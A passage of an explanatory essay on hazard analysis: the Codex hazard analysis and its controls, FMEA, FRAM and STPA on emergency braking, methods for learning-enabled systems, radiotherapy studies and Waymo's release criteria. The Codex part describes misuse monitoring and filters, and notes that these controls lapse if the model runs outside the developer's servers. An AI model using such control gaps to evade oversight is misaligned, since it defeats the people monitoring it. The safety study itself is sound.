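Chen and colleagues tested how faulty code in the prompt affected Codex by placing three solved examples before each new problem. The model wrote worse answers when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing the model to write correct code helped only a little. They concluded that Codex could write better code than it did, and that it fell short because it was trained to imitate what came before.

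Khlaaf and colleagues divide their controls into those that developers could introduce immediately and those that needed research or long-term investment. The immediate ones include:

- documentation that describes the model's limits and the expertise a user needs
- limits on the number of requests, and monitoring for unusual use
- filters on harmful outputs, and a check that the user's intention is clear before the model suggests something sensitive (it should not complete "f" as "female", for instance)
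- tools that scan the generated code for security flaws
- an interface that highlights generated code or adds short delays, so that people review it

The long-term proposals include building a model whose outputs follow the grammar of a programming language, and removing code for surveillance, fake video or cyberattacks from the training data. The paper recommends choosing controls that make the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing the safety gained against the cost.

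### A broad analysis of one assumed use

Khlaaf and colleagues rightly compare their approach to a preliminary system hazard analysis. Drawing on 11 interviews and early survey responses, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) describes how practitioners usually proceed. A mixed group first brainstorms hazards, and a smaller group of safety specialists then refines the list and assigns severity. The Codex team did some of the second group's work but did not go through the product part by part. For example, the published analysis has no entry for a filter that fails or a scanning tool that passes vulnerable code.

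The analysis covered harms ranging from a bug in one function to effects on the labour market, but it concentrated on code generation and set aside other tasks the model could perform, such as classification. Many of the immediate controls depended on access through the API. OpenAI could limit requests, filter answers and watch for misuse only while the model ran on servers it controlled. If someone obtained a copy and ran it elsewhere, most of those controls would disappear and the analysts would have to score the hazards again.

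Chen and colleagues studied research versions of Codex, while a separate production version powered Copilot. They warn readers not to take their analysis as a full account of any product's safety features. Anyone relying on the analysis for Copilot would therefore have needed to repeat at least some tests on the production model, with its filters in place.

### Entries that lapsed as models improved

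The weapons entry in the worksheet depended most directly on what Codex could do. The worksheet rated the hazard "improbable" because Codex could not write code beyond narrow, tightly specified tasks. If the hazard becomes "remote", the score changes from 1E to 1D and senior managers must decide whether to accept it. If it becomes "occasional", the score is 1C and operations must stop. The stated reason for the E no longer applies to models that can write large programs. This does not prove that an amateur with a current model can build a weapon, which also takes materials and expertise, but the old score is no longer a reason to consider the hazard improbable.

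Some of the security findings are out of date for the same reason. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Codex did poorly at writing the commands that attackers use to break into databases, but easily wrote code to encrypt every file in a directory, a component of ransomware. It was worse than basic scanning tools at finding security flaws. The researchers concluded that Codex models did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware "at their current level of capability", but expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding certain kinds of flaw. A reviewer of a later model should repeat these tests rather than rely on the original results.

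Other entries did not depend on the model being weak. Chen and colleagues warn that people may find it harder to stay vigilant as a model improves, because its errors become rarer. In their experiment, the faulty-code problem grew with model size. Biased code and unclear liability could persist at any level of ability. Parts of the analysis would therefore still apply to a more capable model, though some hazards would become more serious and others less.

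Khlaaf and colleagues partly planned for this. The weapons entry calls for continuous evaluation of Codex's capabilities throughout the product's life, but it does not name a review trigger, meaning an event, date or measured threshold that requires a new analysis. They could have based one on their own tests, for instance by reopening the entry as soon as a model could reliably handle four interdependent variables or divide a request correctly among several modules.

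### Khlaaf's case for a defined domain

Heidy Khlaaf, one of the Codex framework's two primary authors, later criticised the framework in the paper that proposed operational design domains for AI in general. Khlaaf published the paper through the security company Trail of Bits on 7 March 2023, although a copy on the preprint server arXiv dates from June 2026. The company announced its new AI safety practice and the paper a week later in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023). Because the paper dates from early 2023, its argument is about models such as GPT-3 and the first version of Claude.

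Khlaaf objects that the framework's hazard sources, such as "application" and "system design", are too general to help analysts identify particular hazards systematically. The framework also leaves unclear how to assess a model with many applications. She proposes choosing an application first, then adding a column to the worksheet for each category of the domain.

Besides the skin-cancer classifier, she gives two example entries. In one, an automated car's software produces an invalid number during a calculation. The number carries through to the speed limit in the module that plans the car's movements, and the car accelerates out of control. In the other, a person who labels training data has to read hateful material about their own gender identity, which could have lasting effects on their mental health.

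The car entry could be this specific only because the analysts knew the application and the design, including that the car's planning module uses a stored speed limit. But none of the three entries deals with a general-purpose model that answers whatever its users ask.

Assessing one use of such a model separately still leaves a lot to examine. The main headings in her lists alone cover 8 kinds of people, at least 5 routes by which harm can arise, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which gives more than 5,000 combinations. Most would be irrelevant, but somebody has to decide which, so even an assessment with a defined domain still needs a quick screen.

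### Screening a model before its uses are known

A developer can reply that it must decide whether to release a model, and to whom, before anyone has defined a domain and before most customers have thought of their applications. Criminals will also ignore the developer's intended uses. The Codex tests support this reply, because Chen and colleagues learned useful things about malware and insecure encryption keys without first choosing an industry or a product.

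The tests still relied on some assumptions about use, though. Someone had to think of malware before testing for it, and a harmful use that nobody imagined would have gone untested. A poor result can also reflect too little effort by the testers, as the difference between one attempt and 100 shows. Such tests can therefore give much stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one.

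In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, comments submitted to a US government agency in 2023, Khlaaf repeats the Codex team's argument for measuring capabilities before assessing risk, but asks for application-specific tests. She considers the full procedures of safety-critical industries too rigorous for less critical AI applications, and would let businesses set the acceptable risk where the potential harm is low and no further regulation is needed.

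The disagreement is smaller if the developer and the customer are responsible for different decisions. OpenAI could use general tests to decide whether to offer Codex and which requests to block. A company that wanted to use Codex for aircraft software would need to test it on its own kind of code, with its own reviewers and tools, before it could judge the risk of an error in flight. The developer could also help keep the model within a stated domain. For Codex, Khlaaf and colleagues suggested in 2022 checking whether the model's answers contained any code, to detect users who were trying to turn it into a general chatbot.

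## Automatic emergency braking: four detailed methods on one design

Codex had no specification, so its analysts had to test what it could do before they could assess its hazards. Automatic emergency braking is a more familiar engineering problem. The system monitors the road ahead, warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react. Engineers can diagram its parts and state what each one should do, so it is a good subject for trying out detailed methods of hazard analysis.

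Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, compared four methods for automatic emergency braking. HAZOP and FMEA are traditional, while the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) and STPA are newer and may be better suited to systems whose parts interact in complicated ways. The comparison uses the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, a model of why people adopt new tools, based on factors such as expected usefulness and effort. It can help a company choose a method its engineers will use, but it does not measure how many hazards each method finds.

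In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) did count hazards. One of them had already used STPA to analyse a collision avoidance system with automatic braking. A second analyst then applied FMEA to the same system without reviewing the earlier results, and the team matched the two lists of hazards.

### The system and its documents

The system has three controllers. The collision controller uses signals from a radar, a camera and motion sensors, along with the car's speed and steering, to estimate the probability of a collision. If there is a risk, it turns on a warning. If the driver does not respond, it alerts the other two controllers. The brake controller calculates how much brake pressure the situation requires, and the engine torque controller cuts torque to almost zero. The driver can still press the brake harder, which switches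 off the automatic system for that collision.

Both analysts worked from the same description and diagram, which the team had compiled from patents and published articles. Such documents show what the parts do and which signals pass between them, as expected for a defined design, but they do not include the code or test results of a particular car.

The command to brake fully is a good example to follow through the four methods, because it can cause harm both when it is missing and when it is unnecessary. A HAZOP team would treat it much as chemical engineers treat the flow in a pipe, asking about deviations such as no braking or less braking than intended. The other three methods start from different information.

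### FMEA: one component at a time

Sulaman and colleagues describe FMEA in five steps:

1. Divide the system into subsystems and components, including the software.
2. Write down the function of each component.
3. List the ways in which each function can fail, with the causes and effects.
4. Score each failure and calculate its risk priority number.
5. Choose measures to prevent the failure or reduce the risk.

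For full braking, an analyst might start with the component that determines the brake pressure. One failure mode is a pressure that is too low. A software defect could cause this, and the effect could be a crash with the car in front. The analyst then considers a pressure that is too high before moving on to the brake actuator, which applies the brakes.

The analyst gives each failure three scores from 1 to 5, for severity (*S*), probability of occurrence (*O*) and difficulty of detection (*D*), and multiplies them:

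$$\text{risk priority number} = S \times O \times D$$

The severity, probability and detection scores are multiplied to give a number between 1 and 125. In Sulaman and colleagues' worksheet, one failure is that the actuator cannot switch from automatic to manual braking. It scores 5 for severity because it could cause a crash, 4 for probability because the component is very complex, and 4 for detection because reviews and tests have only a 20–39% chance of catching the defect. The product is 80, the highest in the worksheet.

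The multiplication can hide serious hazards. An attack that impersonates one of the car's sensors scores only 15, although its severity is again 5, because the analyst considered it very unlikely. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that the number can mislead. This is partly because the scores are ranks, not measured quantities. A probability score of 1 stands for 0.01% and a score of 5 for 50%, which is 5,000 times as likely, but the risk priority number becomes only five times as large.

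Before starting, an FMEA team needs a list of components and their functions. It also needs someone who knows how such components tend to fail, because the method gives little help with thinking of failure modes.

### FRAM: ordinary variation

FRAM, which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed, does not start from failures. It assumes that people and machines always vary a little in how they perform, and that several ordinary variations can combine into an accident. The team first describes each function by six aspects. For full braking, they might be:

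| Aspect | Question | Full braking |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function? | A signal that a collision is likely |
| Output | What does it produce? | A command to the brake actuator |
| Precondition | What must be true first? | The driver has not reacted to the warning |
| Resource | What does it use? | Electrical power and hydraulic pressure |
| Control | What governs it? | The rule that sets how hard to brake |
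| Time | What limits its timing? | The seconds left before impact |

The team then connects the functions wherever the output of one serves as an aspect of another. For example, object detection produces the signal that starts the braking. Next, the team considers how each function's output normally varies in timing and precision, and traces how these variations could reinforce one another. Finally, it looks for ways to monitor or dampen this variation.

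Suppose rain delays the detection of a stationary car by a tenth of a second, the warning lasts a tenth of a second longer than usual, and cold brakes take another tenth to build up pressure. Each delay might be well within its own tolerance, but at 50 km/h (about 14 metres per second) they add a total of about four metres to the stopping distance. An FMEA might not contain any of them, because no component has failed.

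FRAM therefore requires knowledge of how the functions normally perform, as well as their purpose. Test drives or service records can provide this knowledge. A team with only a concept could draw the functions and their connections but would have to guess how their performance varies.

### STPA: commands and feedback

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Its underlying theory, which the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, holds that accidents can happen even when every component works, for instance because a controller has a wrong picture of the situation. An analysis of the braking system might go as follows:

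1. The team states the losses it wants to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the car is too close to an object to stop in time.
2. It draws a diagram of the controllers, with arrows for their commands and for the feedback they receive.
3. It goes through the commands and asks how each could be unsafe.
4. It works out scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command.
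5. It writes safety requirements that would prevent those scenarios.

The third step uses four standard categories. For full braking, the entries might be:

| Category | Unsafe command |
|---|---|
| Not given | A pedestrian is in the road and the driver does not react, but the controller does not command full braking |
| Given when unsafe | The controller commands full braking because of a metal sign above the road while a lorry is close behind |
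| Wrong time or order | The command comes when the car can no longer avoid the collision |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller releases the brakes because the camera loses sight of the pedestrian for a moment |

In the fourth step, the team examines what state the controller infers and why. The driver can take over by pressing the brake. If the software treated even a light touch on the pedal as a takeover, a startled driver who touched it without braking hard would switch off the automatic braking, and the car would not brake fully. The pedal, sensor and software would all have worked as designed. A suitable requirement would be that automatic braking continues until the driver's brake pressure exceeds the system's.

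*Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins's guidance on automated driving, describes this step as the hardest. No systematic method exists for it, so the results depend heavily on the analysts' knowledge and experience.

### Why STPA can start earlier

An STPA team can begin with a diagram of three boxes (the driver, the braking computer and the car), which is enough to fill in the table above. A car maker could therefore decide at the concept stage, before choosing between radar and cameras, that the brakes must stay on when a pedestrian briefly disappears from view. Sulaman and colleagues cite an earlier study of a crew-return vehicle in which STPA produced safety requirements before the detailed design.

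The team can later replace the braking computer in the diagram with its three controllers and examine the commands between them, which reveals more hazards. In Sulaman and colleagues' analysis, for example, the engine may keep pushing the car forward because the signal to limit its air or fuel never arrives. A team with only the three-box diagram would not know that this signal exists.

Every row of an FMEA starts with a component, so the method is less useful before the designers choose the components. A team could enter the whole braking computer as one component and list "wrong brake command" as a failure mode, but the possible causes would all be inside that component. Some researchers do recommend FMEA of software for high-level analysis early in the design. The team can treat planned functions or large blocks as components and add detail later, because the effect of a failure at one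 level becomes a failure mode at the next level up. The team will still have to revise the early version substantially if the designers divide the system differently.

Which method takes more work is less clear. STPA analysts can stop investigating a cause once they find an effective safeguard, whereas FMEA analysts begin by listing all the failures, many of which may turn out to be harmless. Sulaman and colleagues did not measure the time precisely, but the two analysts estimated that they had spent about the same amount. *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (Sulaman et al., 2014), an earlier paper on the STPA half of the work, rated the effort as moderate.

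The FMEA analyst found scoring the risks hardest, while the STPA analyst struggled most with finding causes and designing safeguards. Each analyst rated only their own method, so the difficulty ratings may reflect the analyst as much as the method.

### What FMEA and STPA found

The two analyses of the braking system together produced 30 different hazards:

| Found by | Hazards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
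| Both methods | 11 | The car does not brake because the command never arrives; the warning to the driver fails |
| STPA only | 11 | A false signal makes the car brake without need; the engine torque stays high because a signal is missing |
| FMEA only | 8 | The actuator cannot switch to manual braking; an attacker pretends to be a measuring device |

These figures come from the article's matching table. Its diagram shows 13 shared hazards and only 9 found by STPA alone. The counts differ because the diagram counts shared hazards by FMEA row, and two STPA hazards each correspond to two rows.

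Supporters of STPA had argued that it finds more hazards from software, human behaviour and component interactions than older methods. Sulaman and colleagues note that many of the favourable comparisons came from people who had helped develop STPA, and their own study only partly supports the argument. FMEA found about as many software hazards as STPA, but STPA found every component-interaction hazard that FMEA found. STPA also gave more detailed causes, including delayed and missing signals, while the FMEA often recorded little more than a software defect.

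Neither method found a hazard from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but that explanation is not entirely convincing, since the driver receives a warning, decides whether to act on it and can override the automatic brakes. A driver might also pay less attention because the car has such a system. The documents describe the driver mainly as someone who does or does not respond, which may have led both analysts to overlook such behaviour.

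Two people each analysed one fairly simple system, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience, and the STPA analyst had five years in safety research. Matching the hazards also required judgement, and the reviewer of the first version moved one hazard to the shared list. The article uses false brake activation to explain what a failure mode is, yet the matching table lists unwanted braking from a false signal as found only by STPA.

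There is also no complete list of the system's true hazards against which to score either method. The overlap allows a rough estimate, using a formula that ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. STPA found 22 hazards, FMEA found 19 after merging the duplicate rows, and 11 were on both lists:

$$\frac{22 \times 19}{11} = 38$$

STPA found 11 of the 19 hazards on the FMEA list, or 58%. If it also found 58% of all the hazards, there are about 38 in total, including about 8 that both methods missed. The formula assumes that the methods work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Both assumptions are doubtful here. Analysts who read the same documents are likely to share blind spots, which would make the estimate too low, but methods designed to find different things overlap less, which would make it too high. The estimate is still a reason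 not to treat the combined list of 30 as complete.

### When a component learns from data

In the braking system that Sulaman and colleagues analysed, engineers specify how the controllers calculate collision risk. Newer systems may use machine learning for that calculation or for the braking decision. An analyst can still draw the learned component as a box and ask what happens if it brakes too late, but the cause of the late braking may lie in how the developers trained the component.

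*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. All but two modelled only the system in operation, and none analysed the inside of the learned component. Qi and colleagues propose an extension, DeepSTPA, which adds the developers and their work to the control diagram. It also divides the model into its layers, the successive stages of calculation inside a neural network.

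The test case is an emergency braking system that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Its developers must create simulated traffic situations and define the reward. If the simulation contains no cyclists, or the reward penalizes hard braking too strongly, the car may brake late even though every component runs correctly. A diagram that includes these decisions prompts the team to ask about them.

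DeepSTPA requires much more information than ordinary STPA, such as training records and a description of the network. A car maker that buys the component from a supplier may have neither. Qi and colleagues compare the two methods mainly by their diagrams, reasoning that more control actions allow analysts to identify more unsafe ones. This is true, but a larger diagram almost automatically produces a longer list of unsafe actions, whether or not the extra entries matter.

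### PHASE and its three AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether STPA suits AI systems outside traditional engineering. They applied it to three:

| System | Type of model | Who decides | How the analysts learned about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, in the Netherlands | Linear regression, a simple statistical formula | A clinician | A meeting with developers and an academic article |
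| Personalised insulin doses for an artificial pancreas, in Canada | Reinforcement learning | The system itself | Monthly meetings with two researchers |
| Images for video storyboards | Text-to-image models, many of which use transformers, the type of network behind most language models | An artist | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

Rismani and colleagues found that the steps of STPA applied with only a few adaptations. They turned these adaptations into a guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), for people without training in system safety.

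The first adaptation widens the range of losses. For the sepsis warning, the losses include the death of a baby but also the loss of patients' privacy and of a doctor's reputation. For the image generator, they include losses of creativity and diversity but not loss of life. Because the relevant losses vary so much, PHASE tells analysts to consult published lists of AI harms, regulations for the industry and the people the system affects.

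PHASE also extends the control diagram to the people who build the system. The analysts drew three diagrams for each of the three systems, with separate ones for stages such as data preparation, model development and use. In the data diagram for the sepsis warning, teams of people control the dataset. The direction of control can also depend on hospital policy. The warning is feedback to doctors if they may ignore it, but it controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. An error in the warning is much harder to stop when doctors must act on it.

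Rismani and colleagues sort the unsafe actions into three types:

- a controller malfunctions, for example when the insulin pump does not release enough insulin
- people make a poor design decision or misuse the system, for example by setting the threshold of an image filter badly
- people fail to communicate or coordinate, for example when model developers receive the wrong safety requirements

One of their examples of a poor design decision shows how an analysis of the finished product could miss such a fault. The team that prepares the sepsis data might include measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model could then appear accurate in tests because it had partly learned to recognise when doctors suspected sepsis. In use, it would help least before anyone suspects an infection, which is when help matters most.

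The scenarios behind the unsafe actions often involved missing feedback between teams. For instance, developers often train a model on a dataset that another group collected earlier, with no regular way to report problems to that group or learn about its decisions. An FMEA of the model alone would probably miss this gap.

Rismani and colleagues found that analysts can draw a useful boundary around the model only to a limited extent, because developers do not control what a model learns. The analysis can identify who should test the insulin model and what happens if they do not, but it cannot replace the tests.

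The evidence for PHASE is the analysts' own experience with the three systems and comments from four people who tried an early draft. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and the team checked the results against published research and with experts. The study shows that STPA can identify relevant hazards for AI. Because the team did not run a second method on the same systems, it does not show that STPA identifies more of them than a method that takes less work.

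### Guide words for training data

HAZOP also needs changes before it can cover a learned component. Hawkins describes a version for automated driving with separate guide words for perception, planning and action. The planning guide words include "conflicting" and "physically not possible". These words help a team examine what the car does, but they do not prompt the team to examine the training data.

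Qi, Conmy and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, address this with a method called HILLS. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an image-recognition model to find a dock. The team divides the analysis into three levels: the whole vehicle, the development of the model, and the inside of the model. At the development level, the nodes are activities such as data collection and labelling, where a chemical engineer would have sections of pipe. Some guide words then need new meanings:

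| Guide word | Original meaning | Meaning in HILLS | Possible example for a braking camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | A qualitative change | An incomplete definition or setting | The labels have no category for pushchairs |
| Less | Too little of an additive | Too little data | The dataset contains few images taken at night |
| More | Too much of an additive | A large amount of data | Thousands of similar motorway images outweigh the city streets |

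At the vehicle level, HILLS works much like an ordinary HAZOP. For example, when no data flows from the camera to the model, the vehicle may drift erratically. Possible safeguards include a second guidance system that uses sound and a rule to keep a safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain. At the development level, the method produces "latent hazards", which cannot cause an accident directly. One is low prediction accuracy, which could result from labelling mistakes or missing data. The team then has to connect each latent hazard to an accident at the vehicle level.

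These connections are the hardest part to assess. The guide word "less" prompts a team to ask whether there are too few night images, but it gives them no way to determine how many would be enough or how much an extra thousand would reduce the chance of a crash. HILLS includes an initial proposal to estimate such relationships with a network of probabilities, which would also need data. The method is probably most useful once developers have described how they collect and label the data, while changes are still practical.

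### Whether more depth finds more hazards

A finer analysis nearly always produces more entries, but entries from different methods are hard to compare. Hawkins cites a 2018 analysis of a lane-centring system. The analysts applied seven HAZOP guide words to each of 24 functions (168 combinations) and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions. STPA of the same system produced over 1,000 causal factors. One malfunction can have many causes, so the two counts cannot be compared directly.

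Many more analyses exist for radiotherapy, where a small error in the dose or position of a radiation beam can seriously harm a patient. Hospitals have used hazard analysis to look for such errors in advance. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 studies. Three quarters used FMEA, 10% used methods derived from it and 10% used STPA. One study applied both FMEA and STPA to radiosurgery, which delivers a few very precise, high doses. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. These totals count different things, as they did for the lane-keeping system.

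Even the results of a single method vary widely. In the radiosurgery studies, FMEA teams listed between 99 and 409 failure modes. One of these studies recorded 135, 104 and 146 at its three sites. Two STPA studies of the same model of treatment machine identified 144 and 110 unsafe control actions. Some of the variation must come from real differences between hospitals and between the parts of the treatment the teams examined, but some probably comes from how finely each team divided the process.

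The effect of finer division is clearest in two FMEA studies of chart review, in which staff check a patient's treatment plan and records for mistakes. One team found 50 failure modes using a simple workflow diagram, while the other found 594 using a more detailed process map. The second team's study contains only three recommendations for reducing the risks, whereas a study of MRI-guided treatment lists 153 failure modes and 144 recommendations. The length of a hazard list is therefore a poor guide to how much a hospital will change.

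More recommendations are not always better. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that the proposed measures tended to increase the department's workload. If a hospital responds to every entry with another manual check, its staff have less time for each check and may be less careful with the ones that prevent the worst errors.

In the braking comparison, adding the FMEA to the existing STPA raised the number of different hazards from 22 to 30 but roughly doubled the work. The FMEA also revealed the failure to switch to manual braking, which was one of its highest-scoring entries. A team that has already examined every command may therefore learn more from a second method than from dividing its diagram further. However, one comparison on one system is weak evidence for a general rule.

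The larger chart-review study also offers a way to limit the work. The team first quickly scored its failure modes on a three-level scale, then used the full scoring system only for those that appeared high risk.

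## Waymo: deciding whether a new release may drive

The analysts of the automatic braking system examined one fixed design, but a company that runs driverless taxis keeps changing its design. Before each major change, it must decide how much of its earlier safety work still applies. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has described its procedure in three main papers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) sets out its methods. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company argues that those methods are enough. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a release. Waymo staff wrote all three, so the papers are good evidence of how the company designed its procedure but weaker evidence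 of how well it works.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

Waymo defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase that car makers and regulators also use. Under the international standard ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. The definition allows for some risk, which all driving carries, but sets no numerical limit. A company therefore has to add acceptance criteria, which define what it will judge, and targets, which define how good the result must be. For example, one criterion might compare the fleet's collision rate with that of human drivers on similar roads, and the target would be the highest rate the company will accept.

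*Accelerating the Design Phase* (Nouri, 2024), a thesis on automated driving software, summarises an objection by the researchers Koopman and Widen. They argue that the definition neglects situations that call for moral or contextual judgement and can let risk move from one group of people to another. For example, a fleet might crash less often than human drivers but block ambulances more often. Waymo's criteria partly meet this objection, because reviewers look separately at encounters with pedestrians and cyclists and at cars that obstruct traffic. They also examine individual events, since a good average can hide one dangerous manoeuvre.

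### Hazards in the car, its driving and the service

In the 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues divide hazards into three layers:

- Architectural hazards come from the choice and arrangement of the car's parts. For example, badly placed sensors can leave a blind spot.
- Behavioural hazards come from the way the car drives, such as passing too close to other road users.
- In-service operational hazards come from the service around the car, such as an intruder getting into the vehicle.

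The layers overlap, and a hazard in one may have safeguards in another. If dirt can cover a sensor, engineers might add a cleaning system, program the car to slow down when its view is poor, and have depot staff check the sensors before each shift.

Waymo chooses a hazard analysis method based on the system's type and stage of development. Its options include FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Waymo uses STPA for complex interactions and for its support operations, such as the staff who remotely advise cars that need help. For some of the driving software, it found the existing methods insufficient and developed its own, which it has not described in detail.

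### The twelve criteria

The criteria fall into three groups, according to whether they concern the engineering, the driving or the handling of known problems.

| Group | Criterion | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Completed hazard analyses, and checks on the safety requirements that came out of them |
| | Cybersecurity | Estimates of how hard an attack would be and how much damage it could do |
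| | Verification and validation | A test result for each requirement, and a risk assessment of any that have not passed |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | Performance in emergencies that other road users cause |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity |
| | High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and the rate at which testers discover new ones |
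| | Vulnerable road users | A review of close encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | Rules of the road | Scenario tests, and rates of compliance on real or simulated roads |
| | Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | The cause and worst plausible outcome of each software bug |
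| | Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, with a deadline for fixing each serious one |
| | Field safety | Continuous reports from the road, and the ability to suspend the service |

The engineering criteria are the closest to the hazard analyses that chemical engineers perform. Reviewers check whether the teams' analyses are finished and how thorough they are. For this they need a design description and a list of requirements, but such a review cannot show how the car will behave in traffic, where the possible situations are endless. Six of the twelve criteria therefore deal only with driving.

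Simulation supplies much of the evidence for those six, because driverless cars take a long time to drive enough miles. By September 2020 Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of them without a human driver ready to take over. Even if no serious crash had happened in those 74,000 miles, Waymo could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the rate was no higher than about one serious crash in 25,000 miles.

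Waymo predicts collisions using two kinds of simulated deployment. Engineers can run the new software on recordings of earlier drives, which is fast and covers many miles. They can also test the new software on the road with a trained operator at the wheel. Whenever the operator takes over, the engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise. In both cases they have to model how other road users would have reacted to the car. They then estimate the severity of each simulated collision and compare the predicted collision rates with those of human drivers. Waymo acknowledges considerable uncertainty about both the reactions and the human collision rates. It uses closed-course tests to check parts of the simulation, such as how quickly the car stops under hard braking.

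Waymo compares how the car handles emergencies with how a simulated driver who is sober and watching the road would handle them. This is a stricter standard than the average of all drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at their phones. In each situation, reviewers consider whether a collision happens and how badly it would injure someone. The car must reach a minimum score for each group of situations, so a high score in situations with other cars cannot make up for a low one in situations with cyclists.

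The high-severity assessment also has to account for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. One indicator of how many remain is how often testers find new ones. If they rarely do, the list of known situations may be nearly complete, provided they are still searching in new places and conditions.

### Who decides, and on what conditions

In the 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues describe three levels of responsibility:

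1. Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes targets and then writes and presents a report on the new release.
2. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation.
3. The Safety Board approves the targets and decides on the release. In 2020 it consisted of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams.

Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation cycle, which makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result. The consequences of missing a target are less clear. The 2023 paper states that a miss delays approval and leads to immediate action. According to the 2025 paper, a single failing indicator rarely makes the risk unreasonable, and no criterion formally takes priority over the others. Reviewers use judgement to combine the results, although a single event has blocked a whole deployment.

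The Board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude some operating conditions, such as denser fog, introduce the release gradually across the fleet, limit total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. Suppose the reviewers predict one serious collision per 10 million miles but think the true rate could be up to five times as high. A limit of 200,000 miles for the first few weeks would keep the expected number of serious collisions at or below 0.1 while staff compare the cars' actual performance with the prediction.

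Waymo can impose such limits because it owns and operates its fleet. Its on-call engineers can take some or all of the cars off the road at any hour. A manufacturer that sells cars to the public has much less control after the sale, so Waymo argues that approval methods designed for those cars do not fully suit its fleet.

### How the review varies with the change

Reviewers use the same twelve criteria for every release they assess, but the analyses and tests within each one depend on the vehicle, the operating conditions, the locations and the size of the deployment. Waymo does not publish a checklist for each type of change. Its descriptions suggest roughly the following division:

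| Change | Main things to examine again | What reviewers may be able to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| New city | Local roads, weather and traffic rules; human collision rates there; readiness of the support staff | Analyses of the vehicle, and driving data from similar conditions |
| New vehicle platform | Sensors, blind spots, braking, steering and security | Road-rule requirements, test scenarios, and driving data that still apply |
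| Removal of the human driver | Everything the driver used to catch, including faults and unusual situations | Data from supervised drives, with simulations of what would have happened without a takeover |
| Routine software release | Changes in driving performance, and any decline since the last release | Analyses of unchanged hardware and locations, and relevant data from earlier releases |

Waymo reviews the removal of the driver in the most detail, because the driver is the car's most flexible safeguard. When a brake fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still try to stop it. Waymo therefore specifies backup braking and steering, and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop. In a new city, the company starts with manual driving, moves to automated driving with a trained operator, and removes the operator only after a further review. Driverless service then begins in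 a small area with few trips.

Waymo may hold extra reviews for a new platform, such as a different set of sensors or model of car. Old driving data may then be much less useful, because the software receives different images and measurements. A new city may expose the same car to conditions it has rarely met. The city may be much wetter than earlier ones even if its rainfall is within the approved range, so reviewers may allow fewer miles there at first. If the release allows freeway driving, Waymo also checks whether its support and incident teams are ready for it.

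It is unclear which routine updates need the full review. In 2020 Waymo stated that any decision to use a new version, including a software upgrade, required a readiness determination. *Safe to Deploy*, the company's announcement of the twelve criteria, mentions only "safety-relevant" software updates. Someone must therefore decide whether an update is relevant to safety before the review begins, a decision that management of change in a chemical plant also depends on. Waymo does not explain how this decision is made.

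Other important details remain private. The 2025 criteria show what reviewers consider, but the paper contains no targets, and the high-severity criterion has the letter X where a percentage should be. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Waymo has not published its specific collision-avoidance scenarios and metrics either, and none of the three papers contains the full results of a review. Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024) noted in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* that the company had not disclosed its specific requirements for removing the safety driver.

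### Research prototypes: restrictions in place of evidence

Loba and colleagues had to approve vehicles with a much shorter record. They took part in UNICARagil, a German research project that built four automated vehicles from scratch. In May 2023 the project showed them to the public on a test track, without drivers and with passengers in three of them. The vehicles contained many new components, and the team could not assume that these were as reliable as parts in a production car. It therefore approved their use in five stages:

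1. Manual driving at up to about 5 km/h
2. Manual driving on test sites without that speed limit
3. Automated driving with a safety driver
4. A rehearsal of the demonstration without guests
5. The public demonstration

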